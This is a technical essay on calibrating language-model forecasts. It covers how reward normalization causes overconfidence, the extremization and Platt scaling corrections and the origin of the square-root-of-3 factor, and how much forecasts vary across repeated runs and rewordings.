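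Turtel and colleagues compared two versions of a training method, which comes close to a controlled experiment on what makes a model overconfident. They first used standard group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question four times and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. This version divides each answer's advantage over the average by the spread of scores in the group. The second version omits the division and is otherwise identical.

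Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and two of the four answers are 10% and the other two are 0%. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the 0% answers score better by 0.01. One time in ten it does happen, and they score worse by 0.19. The 10% answers therefore score better on average, as they should with a proper scoring rule. But dividing by the spread of the scores makes all these differences the same size. Training then reinforces the 0% answer nine times for each time it discourages it, by the same amount each time, so the model learns to say 0%. The Brier score is still proper, but the training ignores how much better or worse an answer scored. A tournament with a single prize encourages forecasters to exaggerate in much the same way.

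The results fit this account. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the forecasts made with the division were exactly 0 or 1. In one trace from the first version, the model considered whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. It reasoned that the probability was "extremely low, almost zero" and then reported 0.000. The model rounded away the doubt left in its reasoning, which is the reverse of what happened in the swimming trace.

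The details of a reward can push a model's forecasts far toward 0 or 1, even when the reward seems to favor honesty. This makes it more plausible that human ratings could also shift forecasts, in either direction, but it isn't evidence that they did.

Better calibration from this kind of training may also extend beyond forecasting. *Curating the Future* describes OpenForecaster-8B, a small model trained on questions that software wrote from daily news. Its accuracy, calibration and consistency all improved on events from May to August 2025, and its calibration also improved on benchmarks of science and factual knowledge. The model seems to have learned something more general about how sure to be, since learning only how often news questions resolve Yes would be unlikely to help on those benchmarks.

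Mantic, a forecasting startup, trained the larger gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, also with the Brier score as its reward but without the troublesome division. Its score on questions from Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025 rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of the best general models in the comparison. On this scale, always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect prediction earns 100, so the gain is like giving the actual outcome of a typical question a probability of 69% instead of 65%. Thinking Machines does not report calibration separately, so the improvement could have come from bolder forecasts, more cautious ones or better judgment about which events were likely.

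Mantic's system also gives the model less opportunity to move its final forecast toward 50%. The model describes several scenarios for when the event might happen and gives each a weight, and the software, rather than the model, calculates the probability that the event happens before the deadline. The model could still hedge by adjusting the weights, but it would have to do so before the software calculates the probability.

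## When does pushing forecasts toward 0 or 1 improve them?

If a model's forecasts are too close to 50%, a bot builder can correct them without retraining the model by adding one line of code that moves each forecast away from 50% before the bot submits it. Forecasters call this extremization. They used it on people's forecasts long before language models existed, and Satopää (2014) traces one version back to 1978.

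The usual method multiplies the log-odds of a forecast p by a factor d:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = d × ln(p/(1 − p)).

The corrected forecast is p′ = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d). A factor d above 1 moves the forecast away from 50%, and a factor below 1 moves it closer. With d = 1.73, 75% becomes 87%, 25% becomes 13%, and 50% stays the same.

Platt scaling, a machine learning method, is almost the same operation. It multiplies the log-odds by d and then adds a number c, which shifts every forecast toward Yes or toward No. Alur and colleagues show in an appendix that the two formulas are identical when c = 0.

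### The break-even point

Suppose events forecast at probability p happen a fraction q of the time. Changing the forecast to p′ improves the expected Brier score only if p′ is closer to q than p is. Multiplying the log odds by 1.73 moves a 75% forecast to 87%, and the halfway point between them is 81%. The change therefore improves 75% forecasts if more than 81% of those events happen, and worsens them if fewer do. The threshold is 63% for forecasts of 60%, and 94% for forecasts of 90%.

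Multiplying a forecaster's log-odds by 1.73 improves its score only if the slope of its reliability diagram is above about 1.3. A forecaster with a slope of 1.2 stays too close to 50%, but a factor of 1.73 overcorrects and worsens its score. A forecaster may therefore have been hedging a little even if the correction fails. An improved score doesn't show that anybody hedged either, because averages of several forecasts can need extremizing for other reasons.

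### Why an average can be too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons to push combined forecasts toward 0 or 1 in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. One is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and two forecasters make errors of equal size in opposite directions on the log-odds scale. One says 81% and the other says 99%. Their average is 90%, because the downward error is much larger in percentage points than the upward one. The median of many such forecasts would be about 95%. So would a forecast calculated by averaging the log-odds, although Baron and colleagues say only that averaging log-odds "arguably" avoids the problem.

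Another reason to push an average forecast toward 0 or 1 is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose an event has a 50% probability before anyone looks at the evidence. Two forecasters each find a different clue, and each clue is three times as likely to turn up if the event will happen as if it won't. Each forecaster correctly says 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1, so the average is also 75%. But someone who had both clues would multiply the odds, get 9 to 1, and say 90%. On the log-odds scale, each clue adds 1.10, for a total of 2.20, so the log odds of the average forecast should be multiplied by 2.

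If both forecasters had found the same clue, the right answer would be 75% and the right factor would be 1. If ten forecasters had ten independent clues, the right factor would be 10. The forecasts look the same in all these cases, so nobody can work out the right factor without knowing how much evidence the forecasters share.

Even when forecasters have separate evidence, multiplying their odds can give too extreme a forecast. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two people each see one flip. Anyone who sees heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at two thirds. If both see heads, the right estimate is 75%. Multiplying the odds, as in the example with the clues, would give 80%, which is too high because the flips are evidence about the bias and only indirectly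 about the next flip.

Sometimes an average of forecasts should move closer to 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when forecasters should make this adjustment, which it calls anti-extremizing. For language models, it is most obviously useful when they are overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts on Kalshi questions, made without news, had a calibration slope of about 0.5. Multiplying the log odds of a 90% forecast by 0.5 lowers it to 75%.

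### Away from 50%, or away from the base rate?

The example with two clues started from a prior of 50%, so moving away from 50% was the same as moving away from the prior. Most tournament questions have a different prior. Suppose the prior is 10%, and two forecasters with independent evidence each raise their estimate to 25%. Each clue again triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. Both clues together raise the odds to 1:1, so the pooled forecast should be 50%. But multiplying the log-odds of the 25% average by 2 lowers the forecast from 25% to 10%. This is the prior again, so the correction has removed the evidence from both clues instead of combining it.

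To move a forecast away from a prior instead, write L for the log-odds of the average forecast and L₀ for those of the prior. The corrected log-odds are

L₀ + d(L − L₀) = dL − (d − 1)L₀.

This is Platt scaling with a shift c of −(d − 1)L₀. Fitting both d and c to past outcomes can produce a suitable center. A fixed factor with no shift always uses 50% as the center.

Pushing forecasts away from 50% and pushing them away from the base rate can give very different results on questions about whether something will happen by a deadline. In the first quarter of 2025, 18.8% of these questions resolved Yes in Metaculus's bot tournament. If several runs of a bot average 30% on such a question, multiplying the log odds by 1.73 lowers the forecast to 19%, while multiplying their distance from the base rate's log odds by the same factor raises it to 40%.

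Whether 19% or 40% is the better correction depends on what was wrong with the 30%. If the model had evidence for 19% but shaded its answer toward 50%, lowering the forecast to 19% undoes the hedging. If each run found separate evidence that the event was more likely than usual, raising the forecast to 40% combines that evidence. The two explanations for why extremization works can therefore imply opposite corrections to the same forecast.

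### Where the square root of 3 comes from

Alur and colleagues chose a factor of √3, about 1.73, citing a theorem by Neyman and Roughgarden that concerns a somewhat different problem.

In Neyman and Roughgarden's setting, someone receives forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's economic growth, from k experts. This person knows the prior m but not how much the experts' evidence overlaps. The rule is to take the average forecast A and report

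X = m + d(A − m).

The method pushes forecasts away from the prior on the ordinary probability scale rather than in log-odds. Neyman's later thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes it the same way.

They score a rule by how much it reduces expected squared error compared with reporting the prior, divided by the reduction that someone with all the experts' evidence could achieve. They then look for the factor with the highest worst-case score.

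Two extreme cases with ten experts show why the answer is a compromise. The ideal factor is 10 if each expert has a separate piece of evidence and the quantity is the sum of the ten pieces, but 1 if they all have the same evidence. Plain averaging, which is a factor of 1, captures 100% of the possible improvement when the evidence is the same and only 19% when it is separate. A factor of 1.73 raises the figure for separate evidence to 32% but lowers the figure for the same evidence to 46%.

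Neyman and Roughgarden allow many other patterns of overlap. Their main condition is, roughly, that an expert's evidence adds less the more evidence you already have. This rules out cases in which two experts each hold a random 0 or 1 and the answer depends on whether the digits match. Each expert alone can only forecast 50%, so no way of combining the two forecasts would reveal the answer, even though the two digits together determine it.

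Under this condition, forecasts that disagree little must already be fairly accurate. The proof turns this into an inequality with an adjustable constant a. When k is large, the argument simplifies to

d = 8a/(4a² + 1), with a guaranteed share of about (1/k) × 64a³/(4a² + 1)².

The guarantee is best at a = √3/2, where d = √3. The guaranteed share is then about 2.60/k, compared with 1.87/k for plain averaging.

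For smaller numbers of experts, the recommended factor is

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2)/(k² − k − 1).

This gives 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten. For a single expert it gives exactly 1, meaning no correction, because the theorem assumes that every expert already reports what its own evidence supports, without hedging.

Multiplying log-odds by √3 is therefore a rule of thumb that takes its number from a different rule. It turns an average of 75% into 87%. With a prior of 50%, Neyman and Roughgarden's rule with the same factor would turn that average into 93%, and would turn an average of 90% into 119%, which is not a probability. Neyman and Roughgarden note that other researchers have studied ways to extremize probabilities and that this is not their setting. The factor may still work well in log-odds, but that can only be checked against the forecasting record.

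### What the correction did for the AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues tried several corrections on the average of ten runs, using 498 past questions from ForecastBench. The table shows the Brier scores.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Averaging log-odds, then extremizing | 0.1085 | – | – |
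| Isotonic regression (any rising curve) | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |
| None | 0.1140 | – | – |

The fixed factor of √3 improved the score by 5.6%. Fitting the correction to the benchmark itself, always leaving out the question being scored, did only slightly better. Fitting it to an older set of forecasting questions kept a little over half of the gain, so a correction fitted to one set of questions evidently doesn't carry over fully to another.

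Some of the 5.6% improvement may come from another part of the system. Alur and colleagues also report 0.1076 as the score of the complete AIA Forecaster, in which a supervising model searches for facts to settle disagreements between the runs. The supervisor alone improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1125. If the 0.1076 includes the supervisor's contribution, Platt scaling accounts for about three quarters of the gain.

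Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. The correction barely changes forecasts near 50%, and forecasts near 0 or 1 have little room to improve. It also worsens every forecast on the wrong side of 50%, so it can help only a forecaster that is usually on the right side.

The correction moved the AIA Forecaster ahead of the superforecasters. Its uncorrected average scored 0.1140, worse than their 0.1110. Alur and colleagues recognize that a fair comparison should correct both sides. When they also corrected the superforecasters' forecasts, using the factor that most improved their score (1.72), the AIA Forecaster still did better.

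The superforecasters' best factor is almost equal to √3, but since the theorem is not about log-odds, this is probably a coincidence.

Alur and colleagues did not use 2.27, the best factor for their system, because they found it by looking at the outcomes and wanted to avoid tailoring the system to one benchmark. Extremization has this weakness in general, because anyone who tries enough factors on old questions will find one that improves the score. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives the free choice of factor as a reason for skepticism.

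### The same factor made GPT-5.1 worse

On questions from about two years later, however, pushing forecasts toward 0 or 1 made them worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a search tool on 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 worsened the Brier score by 1.68%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

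The paper is inconsistent about which forecasts Yuan and colleagues corrected. One appendix describes the input as an "initial ensemble mean forecast", which would make it an average of several runs, as in the AIA Forecaster. Another defines it as the first of ten runs. The uncorrected input scored 0.151657, which is the figure for a single run throughout the paper, while the average of ten runs scored 0.141696. The researchers therefore extremized single forecasts, and "ensemble mean" is almost certainly a mistake.

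This result does not contradict the AIA Forecaster result. The earlier test used averages of ten runs, mostly from o3, on questions from 2024. The later test used single runs of a newer model, with a different prompt and different questions. Yuan and colleagues do not report how applying √3 would affect the ten-run average.

A single run should need less extremizing than an average of several runs of the same model, because it doesn't combine evidence from other runs and it contains more random error. Suppose each event in a group has a 75% chance of happening, and each run gives a forecast of 60% or 90% at random. The events given 90% will happen only 75% of the time, so those forecasts are too extreme, while the average of many runs would be 75% and need no correction.

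The result is evidence against the view that current models hedge heavily. If GPT-5.1 had regularly given 60% when its evidence supported 85%, the factor of √3 would have improved its score greatly. Its prompt even included a warning that scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have encouraged caution. Judging by the break-even point, its slope was probably below 1.3, so it may have hedged mildly. The difference of 1.68% could also be partly luck. Yuan and colleagues tested whether their own method beat Platt scaling, but they didn't test whether Platt scaling differed from the uncorrected forecasts.

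The right correction also depends on the information a model is given. In Murphy's preliminary tests, Platt scaling raised Kimi K2.5's Brier Index by 0.72 points when the model was given a market price and by 1.48 points when it wasn't. A second version, which allowed a separate shift for each source of questions, raised it by 0.98 and 1.80 points, respectively. The separate shifts presumably helped because base rates differ between sources.

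### Corrected forecasts that no longer add up

Extremization can also make consistent forecasts inconsistent. Suppose a model gives the three candidates for an office 50%, 30% and 20% chances of winning. Extremizing each forecast separately by a factor of √3 changes them to 50%, 19% and 8%, which sum to 77%. Someone who held those probabilities would think it fair to sell a ticket on each candidate for a total of 77 cents, although one of the tickets is certain to pay a dollar.

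The problem again comes from measuring distance from 50%. With three candidates and no evidence, the natural forecast is 33% each. Because 33% is below 50%, the formula lowers it to 23%, as if there were evidence against each candidate. The three forecasts then sum to 69% instead of 100%.

A builder who knows that the questions belong together can avoid this by raising each probability to the power d and dividing each result by their total. The three candidates then get roughly 62%, 26% and 13%, which sum to 100% before rounding. With two outcomes, this method is the same as the ordinary formula, so Yes and No forecasts that sum to 100% still do so after the adjustment.

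When a model's forecasts for an event and its opposite don't add up to 100%, extremization usually widens the gap. If the model gives the event 70% and its opposite 40%, extremization changes these to 81% and 33%, and the excess over 100% grows from 10 points to 14. Yuan and colleagues measured this effect by asking GPT-5.1 about events and their opposites and squaring the gap for each pair. Extremization increased the average squared gap by 61%.

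They also tested chains of events in which each implies the next, such as winning by at least 5% and winning by at least 1%. Extremization keeps a correctly ordered chain in order, but it can widen an existing error. If a model gives the larger win 50% and the smaller win 40%, extremization leaves the 50% unchanged and lowers the 40% to 33%. In their test, these violations grew by 5.3%.

Extremizing reduced the squared error by 4.9% on sets of three or more mutually exclusive outcomes. Despite the example of the three candidates, this would happen if the original forecasts often summed to more than 100%. Forecasts of 60%, 40% and 30% sum to 130%, and extremizing them lowers the total to 119%. The correction would then reduce the inconsistency only because its downward bias on the total happens to offset the model's upward bias.

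### A hidden belief, pooled evidence or a statistician's knowledge

Suppose a bot's runs average 75%, the builder submits 87%, and events with such forecasts turn out to happen about 87% of the time. There are at least three possible explanations for the 12-point gap, and they have different implications for what the model believes.

One explanation is that the model's credence was already about 87% but it reported a less confident forecast, which extremizing corrects. Alur and colleagues give this explanation when they blame hedging. If it were right, extremizing should also improve single runs, but it did not improve GPT-5.1's. The explanation also fits poorly with the superforecasters, whose combined forecasts needed extremizing too. It might still be true of o3, since Alur and colleagues do not report the best extremizing factor for its single runs.

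Another possibility is that 75% was each run's actual credence, but the runs had found different evidence that together supported 87%. This explanation fits the superforecasters well, because several people contributed to each combined forecast. Satopää similarly concludes that if aggregates of people's forecasts do better when they can go beyond the range of the individual forecasts, the forecasters probably have different information and are not just making random errors around the same estimate.

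It is less clear that ten runs of one model have much separate evidence. In the AIA Forecaster, each run chooses its own searches, so some runs find articles that others miss. But they all use the same model and mostly read about the same events. Kimi's larger gain without a market price could mean that a shared price left the runs with less separate evidence to combine, or that the price gave the model less reason to hedge.

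Baron and colleagues' other reason for pushing forecasts toward 0 or 1, random error near those extremes, seems to explain little here. Taking the median of a set of forecasts largely avoids that problem, but the median of the AIA Forecaster's ten runs scored 0.1138 without any correction, almost the same as the average.

On the remaining account, the model's credence really is 75%, and that credence is too low. The statistician knows from past outcomes that events this model forecasts at 75% happen 87% of the time. The model lacks this information, so the statistician contributes the extra 12 points. Similarly, a teacher who knows that a student always underestimates her exam results can improve on the student's predictions without learning anything about what she secretly expects.

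This account is hard to reject because it fits nearly any successful correction. But the statistician contributes fairly little. Multiplying log-odds by a positive number never changes the order of the forecasts, so the ranking of events by likelihood still comes entirely from the model. The statistician also needed to know very little about this particular model, since a factor fixed in advance did better than one fitted to another dataset.

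More than one of these accounts can be true. For the AIA Forecaster, the explanation is probably a mixture of some pooled evidence, a run of questions on which bold forecasts happened to score well, and a smaller amount of hedging. GPT-5.1's result makes a large hidden belief unlikely for that model, but nobody has tested all three accounts on the same model and questions.

### An experiment to tell them apart

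Such a test would use one model and a few hundred live questions, and vary the number of runs and the news each run receives. In one condition, ten runs would read the same set of articles. In another, each of the ten runs would read a different share of those articles. The researcher would average the log-odds in each condition, to avoid the bias near 0 and 1, and find the best factor after the questions resolved.

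In separate prompts, the researcher would also offer the model tickets at various prices, each paying one dollar if a given event happens. A model with a credence of 75% should refuse to pay 80 cents, while one with a credence of 87% should accept. Smolin and Wilder's experiments show that strong models' decisions closely track their stated probabilities, but those results mostly concern which cases a model considers more likely. A model that acted on 87% whenever it said 75% could still rank cases just as well.

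| What the correction does | Best factor for one run | Effect of dividing the news among runs | Price at which the model stops buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers an understated belief | Above 1 | Little | About 87 cents |
| Pools evidence | About 1 | Raises the best factor | About 75 cents |
| Adds the statistician's knowledge | Above 1 | Little | About 75 cents |

Random error lowers the best factor for single runs, so it could mask some hedging. In the condition where ten runs read the same articles, averaging removes most of this error without adding new evidence, so a best factor well above 1 would point to hedging or to a mistaken sense of how sure to be. The ticket prices would then distinguish between the two.

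Questions with low base rates provide another check. If a model puts a set of by-deadline events at 30% and about 19% of them happen, its forecasts were too close to 50%. If about 40% happen, the model's runs had separate evidence that averaging failed to combine. About 80 such forecasts would usually be enough to tell these results apart. Estimating the best factor for pushing forecasts toward 0 or 1 takes more data. With 400 independent questions and forecasts mostly around 25% or 75%, the factor's standard error would be about 0.1, small enough to distinguish a factor of 1 from 1.3.

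Yuan and colleagues could do part of this with the ten GPT-5.1 forecasts they already have for every question. They could calculate the best extremization factor for one run and for averages of two, five and ten runs. If the factor rose steadily, that would suggest that averaging creates most of the need for extremization. Because they did not control what each run read, the comparison would not show whether averaging has this effect by combining separate evidence or by removing random error.

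## Does the same model give the same probability twice?

A model asked the same question twice on the same day might answer 55% and then 70%. If a person did that without learning anything in between, we would doubt that she had a settled opinion. Because runs disagree, an average of ten can need a different correction from a single run.

### One question, five runs

Murphy ran the BLF agent five times on a question from Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025. The question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed that January. Every run started at 50%. The final forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One run ended at 28%, and the correct answer was No.

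In that run, the model lowered its probability to 5% after its first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It then opened a page on the site, took account of Trump's order and a changed label on Google Maps, and raised its probability to 65%. The estimate stayed there through seven steps of mostly inconclusive searching. The model finally submitted 28%, reasoning that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images that somebody has to edit by hand.

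Two runs of the same model can give different probabilities for several reasons. The software picks each word partly at random, and the model then reads its own words as it continues, so an early word can change the whole argument. The runs may also use different search queries and find different articles. One run may start from how often renamings succeed and another from how often websites follow government orders, which are very different base rates. Alur and colleagues say similarly that a run of the AIA Forecaster can miss a key fact, rely too heavily on a wrong base rate, or produce an outlier by chance. The wording of the question also affects the probability, but repeated runs of one prompt can't show this effect.

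### What averaging removes

The Brier score shows exactly how much this disagreement costs. Let p(1), …, p(K) be the forecasts from K runs on one question, m their mean and o the outcome. Each run's error has two parts:

p(i) − o = (p(i) − m) + (m − o).

Squaring this and averaging over the runs gives two squared terms and a cross term, 2(m − o) × average of (p(i) − m). The cross term is zero, because deviations from a mean cancel out. Therefore

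average of (p(i) − o)² = (m − o)² + average of (p(i) − m)².

The average Brier score of single runs equals the Brier score of their mean forecast plus the variance between runs. On the WorldAtlas question, the mean forecast scored 0.57², or about 0.32, and the variance was 0.04, so the single runs averaged about 0.36. The mean forecast does better than a typical run, but an individual run can still beat it, as the 28% run did with a score of 0.08.

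The identity is algebraic, so it would hold even for ten random numbers. A better score from averaging is therefore no evidence that the average is the model's actual belief.

We can estimate the spread between runs from published scores. On past ForecastBench questions, a single run of the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. The difference of 0.0042 is the variance of the ten runs around their own mean. Ten runs lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of all possible runs, so we divide by 0.9 and get 0.0047. The square root gives a typical spread of about 7 percentage points. We calculated this figure ourselves, as Alur and colleagues do not report a spread. Some questions will have almost no spread and others as much as the WorldAtlas question.

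The same calculation gives a larger spread for GPT-5.1 with a search tool. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, averaging ten runs cut the Brier score by 6.57%, from 0.1517 to 0.1417, which implies a spread of about 10 points. However, the 0.1517 comes from a single run per question. If those runs scored unusually well or badly, the true spread could be between about 7 and 13 points.

If σ² is the variance between runs, the expected score of an average of K runs is S + σ²/K, where S is the score with unlimited runs. The table applies this formula to both systems. The scores for one and ten runs are published, and the rest are calculated.

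| Runs averaged | AIA Forecaster | GPT-5.1 with search | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1182 | 0.1517 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1159 | 0.1461 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.1145 | 0.1428 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1140 | 0.1417 | 90% |
| Unlimited | 0.1135 | 0.1406 | 100% |

Alur and colleagues found this pattern when they generated 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 prediction market questions and resampled them in groups of different sizes. The score improved sharply from one run to five and only modestly from five to fifteen. They settled on ten runs. Metaculus's own bots use five, which gives them most of the benefit.

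Variance between runs makes up only about 4% of the single-run score for the AIA Forecaster and 7% for GPT-5.1. The rest comes from mistakes that every run makes and from real uncertainty about the events, and averaging more runs removes neither. Still, Alur and colleagues' description of averaging as "absolutely essential" for top performance is fair when forecasters are only a few thousandths of a Brier point apart.

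### Spread with and without new evidence

If a model reads different articles in two runs, its forecasts should differ. A perfectly rational agent's forecasts would also vary, since it should be more skeptical in a run where it learns about the fixed map images than in one where it doesn't. Given identical evidence, it would make the same forecast every time.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-120b on resolved news questions, then took five forecasts from each version on each of 965 new questions. They gave all five runs on a question the same summaries of news articles. For the version trained on the Brier score, single forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.1648, and the median of five scored 0.1610. If we treat the median as a mean, this implies a spread of about 7 percentage points across runs on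 the same question.

That is about as large as the AIA Forecaster's spread, even though each AIA Forecaster run does its own searches. A model's probability can therefore vary by several points without any new evidence. The models and questions differ, so the comparison can't show how much searching adds. In the WorldAtlas run, the probability also fell from 65% to 28% in one step, which Murphy attributes to the agent combining two concerns it already had rather than to a new search result.

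Part of the variation on identical evidence may arise because each run finds a different selection of the relevant arguments. An ideal reasoner would combine them all at once, but people don't. Someone who thinks about a problem twice may notice something new the second time, and we don't conclude that she had no opinion before. Variation of this kind shows a limit on reasoning, which is less damaging to the idea that a model has a credence than picking a number at random would be.

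How the agent keeps its notes also affects the spread. On market questions, adding BLF's running summary of the evidence cut the average standard deviation of forecasts from 9.4 points to about 3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 10.5 to about 3 with Gemini 3 Flash, but raised it slightly with GPT-5.4. All of these runs included the market price, which probably reduced the spread.

The summary made the Gemini models' forecasts more accurate as well as more consistent. Murphy averaged five runs per question, which removed most of the noise, yet the Brier Index on market questions still rose by 5.3 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is equivalent to the Brier score falling from about 0.045 to 0.025. If the spread was similar across questions, the smaller variance explains less than a tenth of that fall. The average forecast must also have improved, perhaps because the summary led to better searches,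 though Murphy could not test that.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports much more stability, but its measure depends on how much the inputs differ. A model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance came from differences between the responses and 4% from differences between repeated forecasts. If a bot's forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, a spread of 6 points between runs also accounts for 4% of the variance. The result is therefore compatible with spreads close to the AIA Forecaster's.

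### The same question in different words

Rewording a question without changing its meaning adds no evidence, so it shouldn't change the forecast. Yuan and colleagues tested this by also asking GPT-5.1 for the probability of the opposite event. If the model's probabilities for each event and its opposite always added up to 1, its Brier score would be the same on both sets of questions. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the opposites.

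Their figures can also be used to roughly separate the effect of wording from chance. With single runs, the sum of the two forecasts typically differed from 100% by 22 points (the square root of the average squared gap). With averages of ten runs, it differed by 11. If chance variation between runs were the only cause, averaging ten runs would cut the squared gap by 90%, but it fell by 76%. This implies a typical spread of 14 points per run, and a gap of about 8 points between the versions that would remain however many runs were averaged. The 14-point spread is larger than the 10 points implied by the Brier scores, probably because answers to the opposite questions vary more. The remaining gap may not be due to wording alone, since a negative question can also lead the model to search for different things.

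In other tasks, some rewordings change a model's answers far more than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports tests of several versions of an annotation prompt that were intended to mean the same thing. Restructuring the clauses shifted a model's answers by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other versions. Turning verbs into nouns shifted them by 16.5 points from the original, while substituting synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which could easily be chance.

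*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares the effect of rewording a prompt with the effect of rerunning it. Its researchers asked models for advice on high-stakes decisions, describing the same odds as gains or as losses, and ran each version three times. Advice differed much more between the two descriptions than between repeated runs of one description. This held for conversational paraphrases as well as for fixed templates. These results are about advice, though, and a model's probability could stay the same even when the description changes its advice.

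These results are compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding on Prophet Arena that calibration was mostly stable across prompts. If a new prompt raises half of the forecasts by 5 points and lowers the other half by 5, calibration over the whole set may barely change, even though every forecast did. Stable calibration is therefore weak evidence that individual forecasts are stable.

### How certain is a single-run score?

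A leaderboard that runs each model once shows one of many scores the model could have received. Alur and colleagues report the AIA Forecaster's single-run score as 0.1182 in one table and 0.1199 in another. They describe both as the same baseline, in which they pick one run per question at random, so different random picks would explain the gap. With a spread of 7 points between runs and 498 questions, chance alone moves a single-run score by about 0.002 and the difference between two such scores by about 0.003. For comparison, the AIA Forecaster's ten-run average trailed the superforecasters by 0.003 before correction.

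Alur and colleagues warn that researchers who calculate uncertainty by resampling questions alone "dramatically" understate it. This is only partly right. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a model's score on a question into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance between runs on the same question.

When a model answers each question once, each score includes random variation from that run. Resampling the questions therefore captures both the variation between questions and the variation between runs, provided that the run-to-run variation is independent across questions.

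Some luck, however, affects every question in a test. A leaderboard typically uses one prompt for all its questions, so if the wording happens to suit one model, that model's whole score benefits, and neither resampling nor adding questions will reveal the advantage. The same is true of a search service that performs badly on the day of the test. Luck in training also affects the whole score. Turtel and colleagues repeated their training for two scoring rules with three random seeds and found that small differences in overall accuracy depended on the seed. A confidence interval from a single run with a single prompt is therefore too narrow, even if the researcher resamples correctly.

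Repeated runs on the same problem are correlated, so researchers shouldn't count them as independent. The correction used for related tournament questions, 1 + (R − 1)ρ, applies here too, where R is now the number of runs per problem and ρ is the correlation between them. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies it to tests of computer code. Turtel and colleagues had 4,825 forecasts, five for each of 965 questions. The five forecasts for a question share one outcome, so their scores are highly correlated. If the correlation were 0.9, the factor would be 4.6, and the 4,825 forecasts would carry about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. Turtel and colleagues accounted for this correlation by resampling whole questions, keeping the five forecasts together.

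### Bias, information and noise

People are inconsistent too, but their inconsistency is harder to measure because a person who answers the same question twice in one afternoon remembers her first answer. Researchers can run a model again without giving it access to its earlier answer. Models may therefore seem less stable than people partly because researchers can observe their inconsistency directly.

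In 2021, Satopää and three co-authors published a model that estimates human inconsistency indirectly. It divides forecasting error into bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the extent to which forecasts vary with things that affect the outcome, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. The researchers applied the model to data from human forecasting tournaments and found that training forecasters, putting them in teams and selecting talented ones all improved accuracy partly by reducing noise.

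Satopää also worked with Turtel and colleagues on the study of scoring rules, which applies the method to language models. The versions trained on the Brier score and the log score were almost equally accurate, at 0.1648 and 0.1653 respectively. But the Brier-trained version had more information, while the log-trained version almost certainly had less noise than any other trained version. This difference persisted when the researchers repeated the training with other seeds.

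Turtel and colleagues suggest that a noisier forecaster may be fine if someone averages its forecasts, but a less noisy one is better if someone acts on a single forecast. The result is also evidence against using stability to measure how much a model knows, since training made one model steadier than another without making it clearly more accurate.

In this model, noise includes more than disagreement between runs. If a language model misreads a question the same way every time, its runs agree perfectly, but the error can still count as noise. Averaging the runs removes only the part of the noise that changes from run to run.

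### One credence or a spread of answers?

One view is that an unstable model has no single credence, only a distribution of possible answers. On the WorldAtlas question, the average was 57%. The run that produced 28% included an argument for that number, but there may have been no argument for 57% in any run. On this view, the average should not be called the model's credence.

The other view is that the average is the model's credence and each run is a noisy measurement of it, as a bathroom scale shows slightly different weights each time you step on it. This view fits best when the runs cluster around one value and differ for no apparent reason. It fits the WorldAtlas question badly, because the probabilities diverged after the model found different information in different runs.

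Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness by making the software always pick the most likely next token, but it does not necessarily produce the model's best forecast. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, compared zero-temperature forecasts with averages of repeated forecasts on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. For Qwen3-32B, the averages of ten forecasts did better, scoring 0.143 against 0.158 for the zero-temperature forecasts (lower is better).

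If the zero-temperature answer were close to the average of the model's answers, the two scores would be nearly equal. The gap suggests that it is typically about 12 points from the average, although the variance identity doesn't strictly apply here because the zero-temperature answer is not a random draw from the runs. Removing the randomness makes the answer repeatable, but not a better guide to the model's probability judgment.

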